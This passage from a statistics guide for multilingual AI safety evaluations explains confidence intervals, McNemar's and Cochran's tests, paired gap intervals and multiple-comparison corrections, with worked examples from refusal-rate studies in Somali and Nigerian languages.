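For a table of failure rates, the Wilson interval is the best default. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it alongside Bayesian intervals, and evalstats selects it automatically. At very low rates, however, it can miss the true rate too often. If the true rate is 0.17%, 100 trials will produce at least one failure 16% of the time, and even one failure gives an interval that starts at 0.18%. These misses overstate the risk, which is usually less harmful in a safety test than understating it.

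A claim that a rate is below some limit should rest on a Clopper-Pearson interval, because its coverage never falls below the stated level. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) says many regard this method as the gold standard, but that it is overly cautious unless the sample is large. The Wilson interval's good coverage comes partly from averaging the errors at its two ends, and *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) points out that it looks better in two-sided checks than in one-sided ones. With no failures in 100 prompts, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 2.6%, below the Clopper-Pearson limit of 2.95%. A model with a true failure rate of 2.7% would pass all 100 prompts 6.5% of the time, so the Wilson limit would fall below the true rate more often than the promised 5%.

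A Bayesian interval suits a team that wants to make probability statements or has a prior it can defend. In very small samples, the prior strongly affects the interval. With no failures in 14 prompts, the upper end is 22% under the uniform prior and 16% under the Jeffreys prior, so the team should choose a prior before it sees the results.

The *Agresti-Coull interval* is a simplified version of Wilson's that needs only the textbook formula. The evaluator adds two failures and two non-failures to the data, then applies that formula. For 2 failures in 100, this gives an interval of 0.2% to 7.5%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, prefers this interval for its simplicity. Anglin fixes the bootstrap in a similar way, by adding one invented success and one invented failure before resampling.

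The choice of interval hardly matters in large samples with many failures. For 200 failures in 10,000 prompts, the textbook interval is 1.73% to 2.27% and the Wilson interval is 1.74% to 2.29%.

### Repeated answers and clustered prompts

All the formulas so far assume independent observations. If a team collects five answers to each of 100 prompts and finds 10 failures, entering 10 out of 500 in the Wilson formula gives 1.1% to 3.6%, which is too narrow. Anglin recommends replacing the number of answers with an *effective sample size*:

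effective n = n / (1 + ρ(B − 1)).

B is the number of answers per cluster, and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. In the earlier example where 1 prompt in 25 fails half the time, ρ is 0.49. The 500 answers give as much information as 169 independent ones, and the Wilson interval becomes 0.7% to 5.4%.

A second adjustment accounts for a small number of clusters. It multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding value from Student's t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. With 100 prompts, the effective sample size barely changes. If all the prompts came from five templates, the adjustment would halve it.

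The published evidence on this method is mixed. Anglin simulated texts by the same person, which raise the same statistical problem as answers to the same prompt. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, Agresti-Coull intervals covered the true rate 93.0% of the time using the effective sample size alone, and 94.7% with both adjustments. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on the clustered standard error described earlier covered the true rate too rarely in small samples. Of the methods they tested, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster covered it as often as stated. They did not test Anglin's version, and answers within their clusters were much more alike, with an average ρ of about 0.6 (calculated from their settings) against 0.1 in Anglin's simulation. The adjusted Wilson or Agresti-Coull interval should be adequate for a moderate ρ and dozens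 of clusters. The Bayesian model is safer for a handful of templates that each get nearly uniform answers.

If none of the 500 answers is a failure, the data contain no information about ρ. Counting prompts instead of answers is the cautious choice, and it gives an upper limit of 3/100 rather than 3/500.

### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

Readers often compare two conditions by checking whether their intervals overlap. In the earlier example with 2 failures in English and 10 in Swahili, the Wilson intervals are 0.55% to 7.0% and 5.5% to 17.4%. They overlap between 5.5% and 7.0%, but the coin-toss test gave a p-value of 0.04.

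Checking whether two intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference because it adds the two margins of error together, as if both estimates were likely to be far off in opposite directions at once. If each rate has a standard error of s, two 95% intervals separate only when the gap between the rates exceeds 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s. The standard error of the gap between two independent rates is √2 × s, so the gap is significant at the 5% level once it reaches 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.77s. A gap between 2.77s and 3.92s is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

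The opposite mistake is to check whether one condition's interval contains the other's measured rate, which ignores the uncertainty in that measured rate. The Wilson interval for 7 failures in Hindi is 3.4% to 13.7%, which excludes the English rate of 2%, yet the p-value for the gap was 0.18. To judge a gap, the team needs an interval for the difference between the two rates.

### Twenty intervals at once

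The chance that at least one interval misses its true rate grows with the number of intervals, just as the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. If 20 intervals are independent and each covers exactly 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 contain their true rates is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The figure will differ when the conditions are translations of the same prompts, but it will usually be well below 95%.

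This matters most for the worst-looking condition, which is the one that attracts attention. In the earlier example, where all 20 conditions have a true failure rate of 2%, at least one condition shows five or more failures 65% of the time. The Wilson interval for five failures starts at 2.2%, so 65% of the time, the 95% interval for the worst-looking condition excludes the true rate.

For 95% joint coverage, the team needs a higher confidence level for each interval. Bonferroni's method, the simplest choice, divides the 5% by 20, as in the stricter test described earlier. Each interval then has a confidence level of 99.75%, and 1.96 becomes 3.02 in the textbook formula, which widens the interval by 54%. Šidák's variant uses a level of 0.95^(1/20), or 99.74%, which makes almost no difference. Arawjo tested Šidák's widening on intervals for gaps between pairs of conditions and found that joint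 coverage averaged at least 95% for every type of data and sample size, though it fell to 89.7% in the worst case.

The Wilson formula with 3.02 is unreliable when failures are rare, because the bell-curve approximation is poor that far into the tails. For 2 failures in 100, the interval starts at 0.31%. If the true rate were 0.3%, the interval would miss it whenever two or more failures occurred, which would happen 3.7% of the time. A 99.75% interval should miss only 0.25% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval at the same level runs from 0.05% to 10.5%, and for no failures its upper end is 6.5%. Using Clopper-Pearson intervals at this level reduces the chance of missing at least one of the example's 20 true rates from 65% to about 2%.

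Not every table needs the wider joint intervals. A team can print ordinary 95% intervals, state that the 95% applies to each interval separately, and use the joint interval for any row it singles out because of its result.

### A published example

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) is a small study that reports a 95% interval for every headline refusal rate. Dahir gave four open models 100 harmful prompts in English and the same 100 in Somali, and measured how often each model refused. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 English prompts, so their bootstrap intervals had no width. For those two rates, Dahir switched to the Wilson interval, explained why, and reported a range of 96% to 100%. The seven categories of harm have only 10 to 20 prompt pairs each, and Dahir treats those results as exploratory.

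The other cells still use the percentile bootstrap. Aya-23-8B refused 5 of the 100 Somali prompts. The paper gives an interval of 1% to 10% for this rate, while the Wilson interval is 2.2% to 11.2%. Readers can make this correction because the paper reports the number of refused, harmful and unclear answers for every model and language.

The paper doesn't report intervals for the failure rates, but they can be computed from the same counts. Gemma gave harmful help on none of the English prompts (Wilson interval 0% to 3.7%) and 10 of the Somali ones (5.5% to 17.4%). Aya's results go the other way, with 17 failures in English (10.9% to 25.5%) and 4 in Somali (1.6% to 9.8%). Aya refused far less often in Somali, where 91 of its 100 answers were too incoherent or off-topic to count as either a refusal or harmful help.

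## Comparing a condition with the baseline on the same prompts

Most multilingual evaluations send the same requests in every language, so a team can compare the answers to each request in two languages. This *paired comparison* usually detects smaller gaps than comparing the two languages' overall rates.

### How much precision pairing adds

If each language had its own requests, one set might by chance contain more that easily get past the model. When every language uses the same requests, differences in difficulty between requests largely cancel out in the comparison.

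The standard error of the gap follows from

SE²(gap) = SE²(English) + SE²(Swahili) − 2ρ × SE(English) × SE(Swahili).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two results across prompts, with a failure counted as 1 and anything else as 0. It is positive when the model tends to fail on the same requests in both languages. If the two rates have equal standard errors, pairing multiplies the standard error of the gap by √(1 − ρ).

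| Correlation | Standard error of the gap, relative to an unpaired design | Prompts per language an unpaired design needs to match 100 shared prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 400 |

Miller recommends the paired formula wherever it is practicable, since the extra precision costs nothing. (A worked example in that paper puts the reduction in variance at a third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives a half.)

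The correlation of about 0.28 reconstructed earlier from multilingual mathematics results would reduce the standard error by 15%. Randomness in the model's answers keeps correlations low, because a request that fails half the time in both languages will often fail in only one of them on a given attempt. Suppose the model fails half the time on the same 1 prompt in 25 in both English and Swahili, and never fails on the rest. With one answer per language to each of 100 prompts, ρ is 0.49 and the gap between the two failure rates has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the team averages five answers per prompt in each language, ρ rises to 0.83 and the standard error falls to 0.6 points. Repeated answers help more here than they did with a single rate, because comparing the languages on the same prompts has already canceled out the differences between prompts.

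A team that ignores the pairing usually overestimates its uncertainty. *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses* simulated medical studies that match treated patients with similar untreated ones. Confidence intervals that ignored the matching were about 5% to 17% wider than paired ones, and covered the true difference 96% to 98% of the time instead of 95%.

### McNemar's test step by step

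When each prompt has one answer per condition, the standard paired test is *McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Take an invented evaluation with 315 prompts, in which a model fails on 6 prompts in English and 15 in a second language. Four of those prompts fail in both. The team starts by sorting the prompts into a two-by-two table:

| | Second language: failure | Second language: no failure | Total |
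|---|---|---|---|
| English: failure | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| English: no failure | 11 | 298 | 309 |
| Total | 15 | 300 | 315 |

The team sets aside the 4 prompts that failed in both languages and the 298 that failed in neither, because they don't show which language is safer. That leaves 13 *discordant* prompts, of which 2 failed only in English and 11 failed only in the second language.

The team then treats these 13 failures as coin tosses, as in the earlier examples. The chance that a fair coin gives two or fewer heads in 13 tosses is (1 + 13 + 78)/2¹³, or 1.1%, where 1, 13 and 78 are the number of ways to get zero, one and two heads. Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.022.

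Fisher's exact test, a common choice for two independent samples, gives a p-value of 0.07 for the same failure rates. The coin-toss test from the earlier examples treats each of the 21 failures, which split 15 to 6, as a toss and gives 0.08. McNemar's test leaves out the 8 failures from the 4 prompts that led to failures in both the condition and the baseline, so the remaining 13 split 11 to 2. The difference is still 9, but a difference that large is less likely in 13 tosses than in 21.

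The earlier coin-toss results are therefore correct for paired data only if no prompt failed in both languages. With 2 failures in English and 10 in Swahili, the p-value of 0.04 holds if all 12 failures were on different prompts. If both prompts that failed in English also failed in Swahili, then 8 prompts failed only in Swahili and none failed only in English, and the p-value is 0.008.

Readers can't usually run this test from published failure rates. With only the totals of 6 and 15, the prompts that failed in just one condition could split anywhere from 9 against 0 (p = 0.004) to 15 against 6 (p = 0.08). Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, describe the same problem in health research and show how to reconstruct the two-by-two table if the study gives a p-value. Evaluators can prevent the problem by publishing the number of prompts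 that failed in both conditions, or the label of every answer. The totals are enough when one condition has no failures. In Dahir's Somali study, Gemma-2-9B failed on none of the English prompts and 10 of the Somali ones, so the split must be 10 against 0 (p = 0.002, reconstructed).

### Exact, mid-p and approximate versions

The exact test is conservative when there are few discordant prompts. Five failures on one side and none on the other give a p-value of 0.06, so a result can't be significant at the 5% level with fewer than six discordant prompts. The *mid-p* version gives a smaller p-value by counting the observed split and its mirror image at half their probability. The approximate version uses a normal distribution, with z = (11 − 2)/√(11 + 2) = 2.5 in the example.

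Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version gives a false positive at the 5% level across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The last two columns below give their results.

| Version | p-value, 11 against 2 | p-value, 4 against 0 | Average false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.022 | 0.125 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
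| Mid-p | 0.013 | 0.063 | 3.5% | 4.95% |
| Approximate | 0.013 | 0.046 | 4.3% | 5.4% |

Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test, because it is conservative and so has less power. They recommend the mid-p version, or the approximate one for researchers who can accept a false-alarm rate slightly above the chosen threshold. The mid-p version is a good choice for one planned comparison at the 5% level. But an evaluation with 20 comparisons needs a much lower threshold, which their study didn't examine. The exact test is safer there because its false-alarm rate never exceeds the threshold, however low it is set.

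A paired bootstrap, which resamples prompts and recalculates the gap each time, is a poor substitute for the exact test when few prompts are discordant. If 4 of 315 prompts fail only in the second language and none fail only in English, about 1.8% of the resamples contain none of the four. All the others show a positive gap, so the two-sided bootstrap p-value is about 0.04, compared with 0.125 from the exact test. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, uses the exact test for this reason on one of its datasets. The comparisons on that dataset had a median of 18 discordant items, but 20 of the 114 had fewer than ten.

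### An interval for the gap

The p-value depends only on the discordant prompts, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. A split of 11 against 2 gives the same p-value with 315 prompts as with 31,500, although the gap is 2.9 percentage points in the first and 0.03 in the second.

For b prompts that fail only in the condition and c that fail only in the baseline, out of n, the textbook interval is

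(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

This interval has zero width when there are no discordant prompts, just as the textbook interval for a single rate does when there are no events. Converting an exact interval for the share of discordant prompts that fall on one side into an interval for the gap doesn't solve the problem. If they all fall on that side, the upper limit equals the measured gap, as though the true gap couldn't be larger.

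Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, extended the Wilson interval to paired data by testing candidate gaps instead of candidate rates. With no discordant prompts, the limits are ±z²/(n + z²), or ±3.7 points for 100 prompts.

Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, found a method that needs only a calculator. It combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates:

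lower limit = gap − √(u² − 2φuv + v²).

Here u is the distance from the condition's rate down to its lower Wilson limit, v is the distance from the baseline's rate up to its upper Wilson limit, and φ is the correlation, reduced slightly when positive. In the example, u is 1.86 points, v is 2.19 and φ is 0.35, so the lower limit is 2.86 − 2.32, or 0.5 points. The upper limit uses the other two distances.

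The table compares 95% intervals, in percentage points. In the middle case, 2 prompts fail in English and 10 fail in Swahili, including both that fail in English.

| Method | 11 against 2, 315 prompts | 8 against 0, 100 prompts | No failures in either language, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.6 to 5.1 | 2.7 to 13.3 | 0 to 0 |
| Converted exact interval | 0.4 to 4.0 | 2.1 to 8.0 | None |
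| Tango | 0.7 to 5.6 | 4.0 to 15.0 | −3.7 to 3.7 |
| Newcombe | 0.5 to 5.6 | 2.4 to 15.1 | −3.7 to 3.7 |

Newcombe checked ten methods on 9,100 combinations of sample size and true rates, with 10 to 100 pairs in each. On average, the textbook interval contained the true gap 85% of the time, the converted exact interval 78%, and the calculator method 97%. The calculator method never fell below 90% in any combination.

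Tango's interval is a good default, and ratesci's *Paired contrasts*, a guide to a statistical software package, recommends a refined version of it. Tango's interval always agrees with the approximate McNemar test, so it excludes zero when the discordant prompts split 4 to 0, even though the exact p-value is 0.125. With so few discordant prompts, the team should print the exact p-value beside the interval.

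### Difference, ratio or odds ratio

The same table gives several measures of how much worse the second language is. The difference is 2.9 percentage points. The ratio of the two failure rates is 15/6, or 2.5, with an approximate 95% interval of 1.2 to 5.3. The *paired odds ratio* is 11/2, or 5.5, with an exact interval of 1.2 to 51.

The odds of failure are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing. When failures are rare, the odds ratio for two overall failure rates is close to the ratio of those rates. Here, the odds ratio for the overall rates is 2.6. The paired odds ratio is higher because it estimates the change in odds for an individual prompt. If the model almost never or almost always fails on a prompt, even a large change in odds barely affects the failure rate. It would therefore be wrong to say that the model is "5.5 times as likely to fail" in the second language.

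Ratios become unstable when the baseline has few failures. With 10 failures in Swahili and 2 in English, the ratio is 5. One fewer English failure would make it 10, and one more would make it 3.3, while the difference would change only from 8 points to 9 or 7. With no English failures, the ratio has no finite value. The paired odds ratio has the same problem when no prompt fails only in English.

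A common fix for a zero count is to add 0.5 to both discordant counts, as *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) does in a study of code generation. For a split of 8 against 0, this gives an odds ratio of 8.5/0.5, or 17. Adding 0.1 instead would give 81, so the size of the odds ratio depends mostly on the correction. The study uses the difference in percentage points as its primary measure and the odds ratio as a supplement, which is also the right choice for a safety evaluation.

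A difference of 2.9 percentage points means about 29 more harmful answers per 1,000 such requests. But looking only at the difference can make rare failures seem unimportant. An increase from 0.1% to 0.4% is only 0.3 points, yet it quadruples the risk. The ratio is also worth reporting when the baseline has enough failures to give a usable confidence interval.

### Testing all conditions at once

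To claim only that *some* condition differs, a team can use *Cochran's Q test*, which extends McNemar's test to three or more conditions. With k conditions, let G be the number of failures in each condition, Ḡ the average of those numbers, and L the number of conditions in which each prompt failed. Then

Q = k(k − 1) × Σ(G − Ḡ)² / (kΣL − ΣL²).

The first sum runs over conditions and the other two over prompts. If the conditions don't differ, Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

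Suppose the team adds a third language to the 315-prompt example, and the model fails on 9 prompts in that language. Three prompts fail in all three languages, 4 in exactly two and 13 in exactly one. The failure totals for the three languages are 6, 15 and 9, which average 10, so Σ(G − Ḡ)² is 16 + 25 + 1 = 42. The denominator is 3 × 30 − (27 + 16 + 13) = 34, so Q is 7.4 and the p-value is 0.025.

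Prompts that fail in every language or in none add nothing to the denominator, so only 17 of the 315 prompts affect the result. Tate and Brown complained in *Note on the Cochran Q Test* (1970) that textbooks often overlooked this. With so few informative prompts, the chi-squared approximation may be poor. A permutation test avoids the approximation by shuffling the language labels within each prompt thousands of times and counting how often Q is at least as large as the observed value.

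The test assumes that the prompts are a random sample and that each answer either passes or fails. Its null hypothesis, which the IMSL software documentation states in general terms, is that each prompt has the same chance of failure in every condition. This is stricter than requiring equal average failure rates. If answers in Hindi and Bengali tend to fail on the same prompts while answers in Swahili fail on others, the p-value may be inaccurate as a test of equal averages.

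Q also has little power against a single bad condition among many. Suppose an evaluation runs 100 prompts in each of 21 conditions. Swahili has 10 failures, the other 20 conditions, including English, have 2 each, and no prompt fails in more than one condition. Q is 25.6 on 20 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.18, while a planned comparison between Swahili and English gives a p-value of 0.04. A team that named Swahili in advance shouldn't require a significant Q before testing it.

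### The logistic mixed model

A *logistic mixed model* handles the same comparisons and can also use repeated answers, incomplete data and details such as the type of harm. In its simplest form,

log odds of failure = prompt effect + condition effect.

The condition effect is zero for the baseline, so a condition with effect β multiplies the odds of failure on every prompt by e^β. The prompt effects are random in the sense described earlier, usually drawn from a bell curve whose width the model estimates.

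*Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* (Fay, 2020) shows that McNemar's test fits within this framework. Let p be a prompt's chance of failing in English and q its chance of failing in the second language. If the prompt fails in exactly one language, the odds that it failed in the second are q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q)). Under the model, these odds equal e^β for every prompt, however difficult. The ratio 11/2 estimates e^β, and McNemar's null hypothesis is that β is zero.

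The model is more flexible but requires more assumptions. Answers must be independent once the prompt and condition are known, and a condition must shift the log odds of failure by the same amount for every prompt. The second assumption fails if, for example, a translation weakens refusals about weapons but not about fraud. The team can relax it by letting the effect vary across prompts. If a condition has no failures, its estimated effect goes to minus infinity. The team then needs a prior or a similar constraint, and the choice will strongly influence the estimate. For one comparison with one answer per prompt in each condition, McNemar's test is simpler and depends less on assumptions.

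### When the pairing breaks down

A paired test needs a true counterpart for each prompt. If native speakers write 100 new Swahili requests instead of translating the English ones, the new prompts have no English counterparts, and the team has to use an unpaired test. Native writing may produce more realistic attacks, but the gap then also includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets. Adapting individual requests, such as by replacing an American law with a Kenyan one, keeps the pairs, but the gap then measures the combined effect of the language and the adaptation. A mistranslation can break a pair by turning the prompt into a different request.

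The baseline must also match the condition in everything except the feature under study. If the Swahili prompts come inside a role-play and the English prompts are plain requests, McNemar's test is still valid, but a significant result could be due to the role-play. LSR's English baseline, for instance, is unframed. A team can separate the two effects by testing both languages with and without the framing.

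Answers can also go missing, for example because a request timed out or the judge couldn't read the reply. The usual approach is to keep only complete pairs, and *Lost in the Request* counts only items present in both conditions. For Cochran's Q, which compares several conditions at once, the statistics program MedCalc excludes a case if any condition is missing. If each of 21 conditions loses 2% of its answers at random, this rule leaves only about 65 of 100 prompts.

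Answers that aren't missing at random can change the conclusion. In the 315-prompt example, suppose the English answers are missing for 4 of the 11 prompts that failed only in the second language. The remaining split is 7 against 2, and the p-value rises from 0.02 to 0.18. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* proposes a regression-based alternative to the complete-pairs analysis for medical trials. Before trying such methods, a team can compute the p-value twice, counting the missing answers first as failures and then as safe. Here it is 0.18 if all four are failures and 0.02 if all four are safe, so the team should rerun those four prompts before it claims a gap.

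## Correcting for many comparisons

Correction procedures reduce the risk of false positives across many comparisons by requiring stronger evidence for each one. They differ in the type of error they limit and in the assumptions they require about how the comparisons are related. In a small evaluation, the choice of procedure can determine how many results count as statistically significant.

### Four languages with 14 prompts each

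For *LSR*, Faruna wrote 14 harmful requests in each of Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, and paired each with an English request with the same intent. In January 2026 Faruna sent them to Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature zero and counted refusals with a keyword filter. The paper gives rounded refusal rates of about 90% for English, 55% for Yoruba, 50% for Igbo, 40% for Hausa and 35% for Igala. The nearest whole-number counts, reconstructed from these rates, are 13, 8, 7, 6 and 5 refusals out of 14.

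Fisher's exact test for independent samples gives p-values of 0.077 for Yoruba, 0.033 for Igbo, 0.013 for Hausa and 0.004 for Igala. A paired test would need the result for each prompt. The model didn't refuse one of the English requests. If it also didn't refuse that request in Igala, McNemar's exact p-value for Igala would be 0.008. Otherwise, it would be 0.021.

The counts are approximate. Ninety percent of 14 is 12.6, so there may have been 12 refusals in English instead of 13. The four p-values would then be 0.21, 0.10, 0.046 and 0.018.

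The baseline also differs from the other conditions in framing. The English requests are direct, while those in other languages are set in a cultural context, such as a traditional ruler's court, folk medicine or a historical tale. A significant gap could come from this framing rather than from the language. The keyword filter looks for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it may also have missed refusals in the other languages. The procedures below can show whether a gap is larger than chance would explain, but not what caused it.

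### Bonferroni and Holm

*Bonferroni's method*, used in the earlier examples, sets the threshold for each of m comparisons at 0.05/m. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. For example, four tests that each have a 1.25% chance of a false alarm have at most a 5% chance of producing any. The method therefore keeps the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false alarm in the whole set of comparisons (the *family*), at or below 5%, however the tests are related.

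In LSR, the threshold is 0.05/4, or 0.0125. Igala passes. Hausa's unrounded p-value is 0.01275, so it misses by 0.00025.

*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and can accept more gaps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05/1.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and accept only the gaps before it.

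To see why the thresholds can safely rise, suppose that k of the m conditions truly don't differ from the baseline. When Holm's method reaches the first of these, it has accepted at most m − k gaps, all of them real, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k conditions produces a p-value that small is at most 5%.

Igala passes at 0.0125 and Hausa at 0.05/3, or 0.0167. Igbo's 0.033 is above 0.025, so the method stops with two gaps.

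Holm's method never yields fewer significant gaps than Bonferroni's, though the gain is often small. Of the 2,496 tests in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), 1,798 were significant without correction, 1,400 with Holm's method and 1,347 with Bonferroni's. Bonferroni's remaining advantage is that it extends easily to confidence intervals.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

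A team that screens hundreds of conditions may accept a few false alarms as long as most of its findings are real. The *Benjamini-Hochberg* method limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the gaps declared real. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the i-th smallest with a threshold of 0.05 × i/m, and finds the largest i whose p-value is at or below its threshold. It counts that gap as real, along with every gap that has a smaller p-value, even one that missed its own threshold.

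For LSR, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. Yoruba's p-value of 0.077 is above 0.05, but Igbo's 0.033 is below 0.0375, so the method keeps the gaps for Igbo, Hausa and Igala. Uncorrected testing keeps the same three.

The result is often easier to read as adjusted p-values, which a reader can compare directly with 0.05. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of how consistent language models' preferences are, gives the formula:

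q(i) = the smallest value of m × p(j)/j over all j ≥ i, capped at 1.

The 5% is an average over many repetitions of the study, so more than 5% of the accepted gaps in any one table may be false. If no condition truly differs, every accepted gap is false, and the method limits the chance of accepting even one to 5%.

The proof of this guarantee covers independent tests and tests with a certain kind of positive dependence. Comparisons with a shared baseline are positively related because an unusually low English failure count makes every other condition look worse. The proof applies to these comparisons when the tests are one-sided, while the support for two-sided tests comes mostly from simulations.

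The *Benjamini-Yekutieli* method is valid under any dependence between the tests. It divides each Benjamini-Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.08 for four comparisons and 3.60 for twenty. In LSR, the second threshold falls from 0.025 to 0.012, so the Hausa gap narrowly misses significance and only the Igala gap remains significant. With few comparisons, a team that needs validity under any dependence might as well use Holm's method, which kept two gaps significant and controls a stricter error rate.

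### Using the shared baseline

Bonferroni's method works however the comparisons are correlated. When every condition is compared with the same baseline, the correlation is partly known, because every difference from the baseline contains the same baseline error. If all conditions, including the baseline, have equal sample sizes and similar variances, and their results are otherwise independent, any two differences have a correlation of about 0.5.

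*Dunnett's test*, published in 1955 for comparing several treatments with one control, uses this correlation. It calculates how large the biggest of m such gaps would be by chance, and counts a gap as significant only if it exceeds that size. In large samples, a gap must reach 2.44 standard errors with four comparisons and 2.91 with twenty, compared with 2.50 and 3.02 under Bonferroni's method. With twenty comparisons, Dunnett's test is about as strict as a Bonferroni correction for fourteen.

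In LSR, the gaps are 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2 standard errors and the threshold is about 2.5, so only the gaps for Hausa and Igala remain significant under the test. However, the test assumes roughly bell-shaped estimates with equal variances, and a baseline with one non-refusal in 14 meets neither condition.

A *permutation test of the largest gap* doesn't assume a bell curve. The team pools all the answers, shuffles the language labels, recalculates each language's gap from English and records the largest. It repeats this thousands of times. The adjusted p-value for Igala is the share of shuffles in which the largest gap is at least as big as Igala's. With paired data, the team shuffles the labels within each prompt, as for Cochran's Q. The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of shuffles. With 199, it is 1/200, or 0.005.

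Shuffling all the labels assumes that no language differs from any other. If some do, shuffling mixes their answers in with the rest, and the test only approximately controls false alarms among the languages that don't differ.

The table gives the adjusted p-values for the reconstructed counts.

| Language | Unadjusted | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli | Largest-gap permutation |
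|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Hausa | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| Igbo | 0.033 | 0.131 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.091 | 0.115 |
| Yoruba | 0.077 | 0.307 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.160 | above 0.2 |
| Gaps kept | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If English had 12 refusals instead of 13, no difference would remain significant under the Bonferroni, Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg or Benjamini-Yekutieli method. The data give reasonable support for a gap in Igala and weaker support for one in Hausa, subject to the doubts about framing and the keyword filter.

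### Whether the order of the languages means anything

Faruna also interprets the order of the four languages by refusal rate. Yoruba, which has the most text online, has the highest rate, and Igala, which has the least, has the lowest. This fits the theory that safety training is weaker in languages with less training data.

The counts don't support ranking the languages. The largest difference, between Yoruba's 8 refusals and Igala's 5, has a p-value of 0.45 before any correction. A joint test of all four languages gives 0.70. A fairer test of the theory uses all four counts to look for a steady decline in the predicted direction, but its two-sided p-value is still about 0.23. The theory could still be right, but 14 prompts per language are too few for this test to show it.

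The paper's measure of lost refusals, *Refusal Centroid Drift*, doesn't change this, because it is calculated from the same rates. (Its formula is 1 minus the ratio of a language's refusal rate to the English rate, which gives 0.61 for Igala. The reported 0.55 is the difference between the rates instead, and the same is true of the other three languages.)

The paper also says the decline is consistent across four categories of harm, but the 14 prompts average only 3.5 per category. In a category with three prompts, if the model refused every request in English and none in Igala, Fisher's exact test would still give a p-value of 0.10.

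### When a comparison can't reach significance

Fourteen prompts were enough to find a gap in refusals because the refusal rates were far apart. When failures are rare, a comparison may have no chance of passing a corrected threshold. Suppose a model fails on none of 50 English prompts. Another condition needs at least 6 failures in 50 for a Fisher p-value below 0.05. If a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.0025, the condition needs 10 failures, a rate of 20%, because 9 give a p-value of 0.0026. McNemar's exact test requires the same minimum numbers of failures, 6 and 10.

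Conditions with almost no failures can't produce false alarms, but Bonferroni's method still counts them. In 1990 the statistician Robert Tarone proposed leaving them out. For each comparison, the team finds the smallest possible p-value by adding up the failures in the condition and the baseline, then calculating the p-value as if all of them had occurred in just one of the two. The team then finds the smallest whole number K for which no more than K comparisons could reach 0.05/K, and tests only those comparisons, using 0.05/K as the threshold.

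Suppose the English condition has 1 failure in 50. Of the 20 other conditions, one has 10 failures, one has 7, two have 5, and the remaining sixteen have at most 2.

| Failures in the condition | Total with English | Smallest possible p-value | Actual p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| 5 (two conditions) | 6 | 0.027 | 0.20 |
| 2 or fewer (sixteen conditions) | 3 or fewer | 0.24 or more | 1 |

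Four comparisons could reach a p-value of 0.05 or lower, which is too many for K = 1. Only two could reach 0.025, so K is 2. The condition with 10 failures is significant at 0.025, though it would not have been at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025.

The correction holds only if the team chooses the comparisons from the totals alone. Dropping conditions because their gaps turned out small would be selecting on the result. Tarone's argument also fits a study that compares the same two groups on many outcomes better than one with a shared baseline. When English is the baseline for every comparison, the totals together give some information about the English count, so the 5% guarantee is only approximate. In LSR the method changes nothing, because all four comparisons could have reached the 0.0125 threshold.

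### How corrections perform on evaluation data

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Over 2,000 repetitions, the six uncorrected pairwise tests produced at least one false alarm 19.2% of the time. The rate would have been 26.5% if the tests were independent, but tests that share a model tend to produce false alarms together. A Bonferroni correction lowered the rate to 4.2%, and a single joint test of all four models had a rate of 5.2%. The simulation confirms the arithmetic, but it compares models instead of languages and doesn't test the case where failures are rare.

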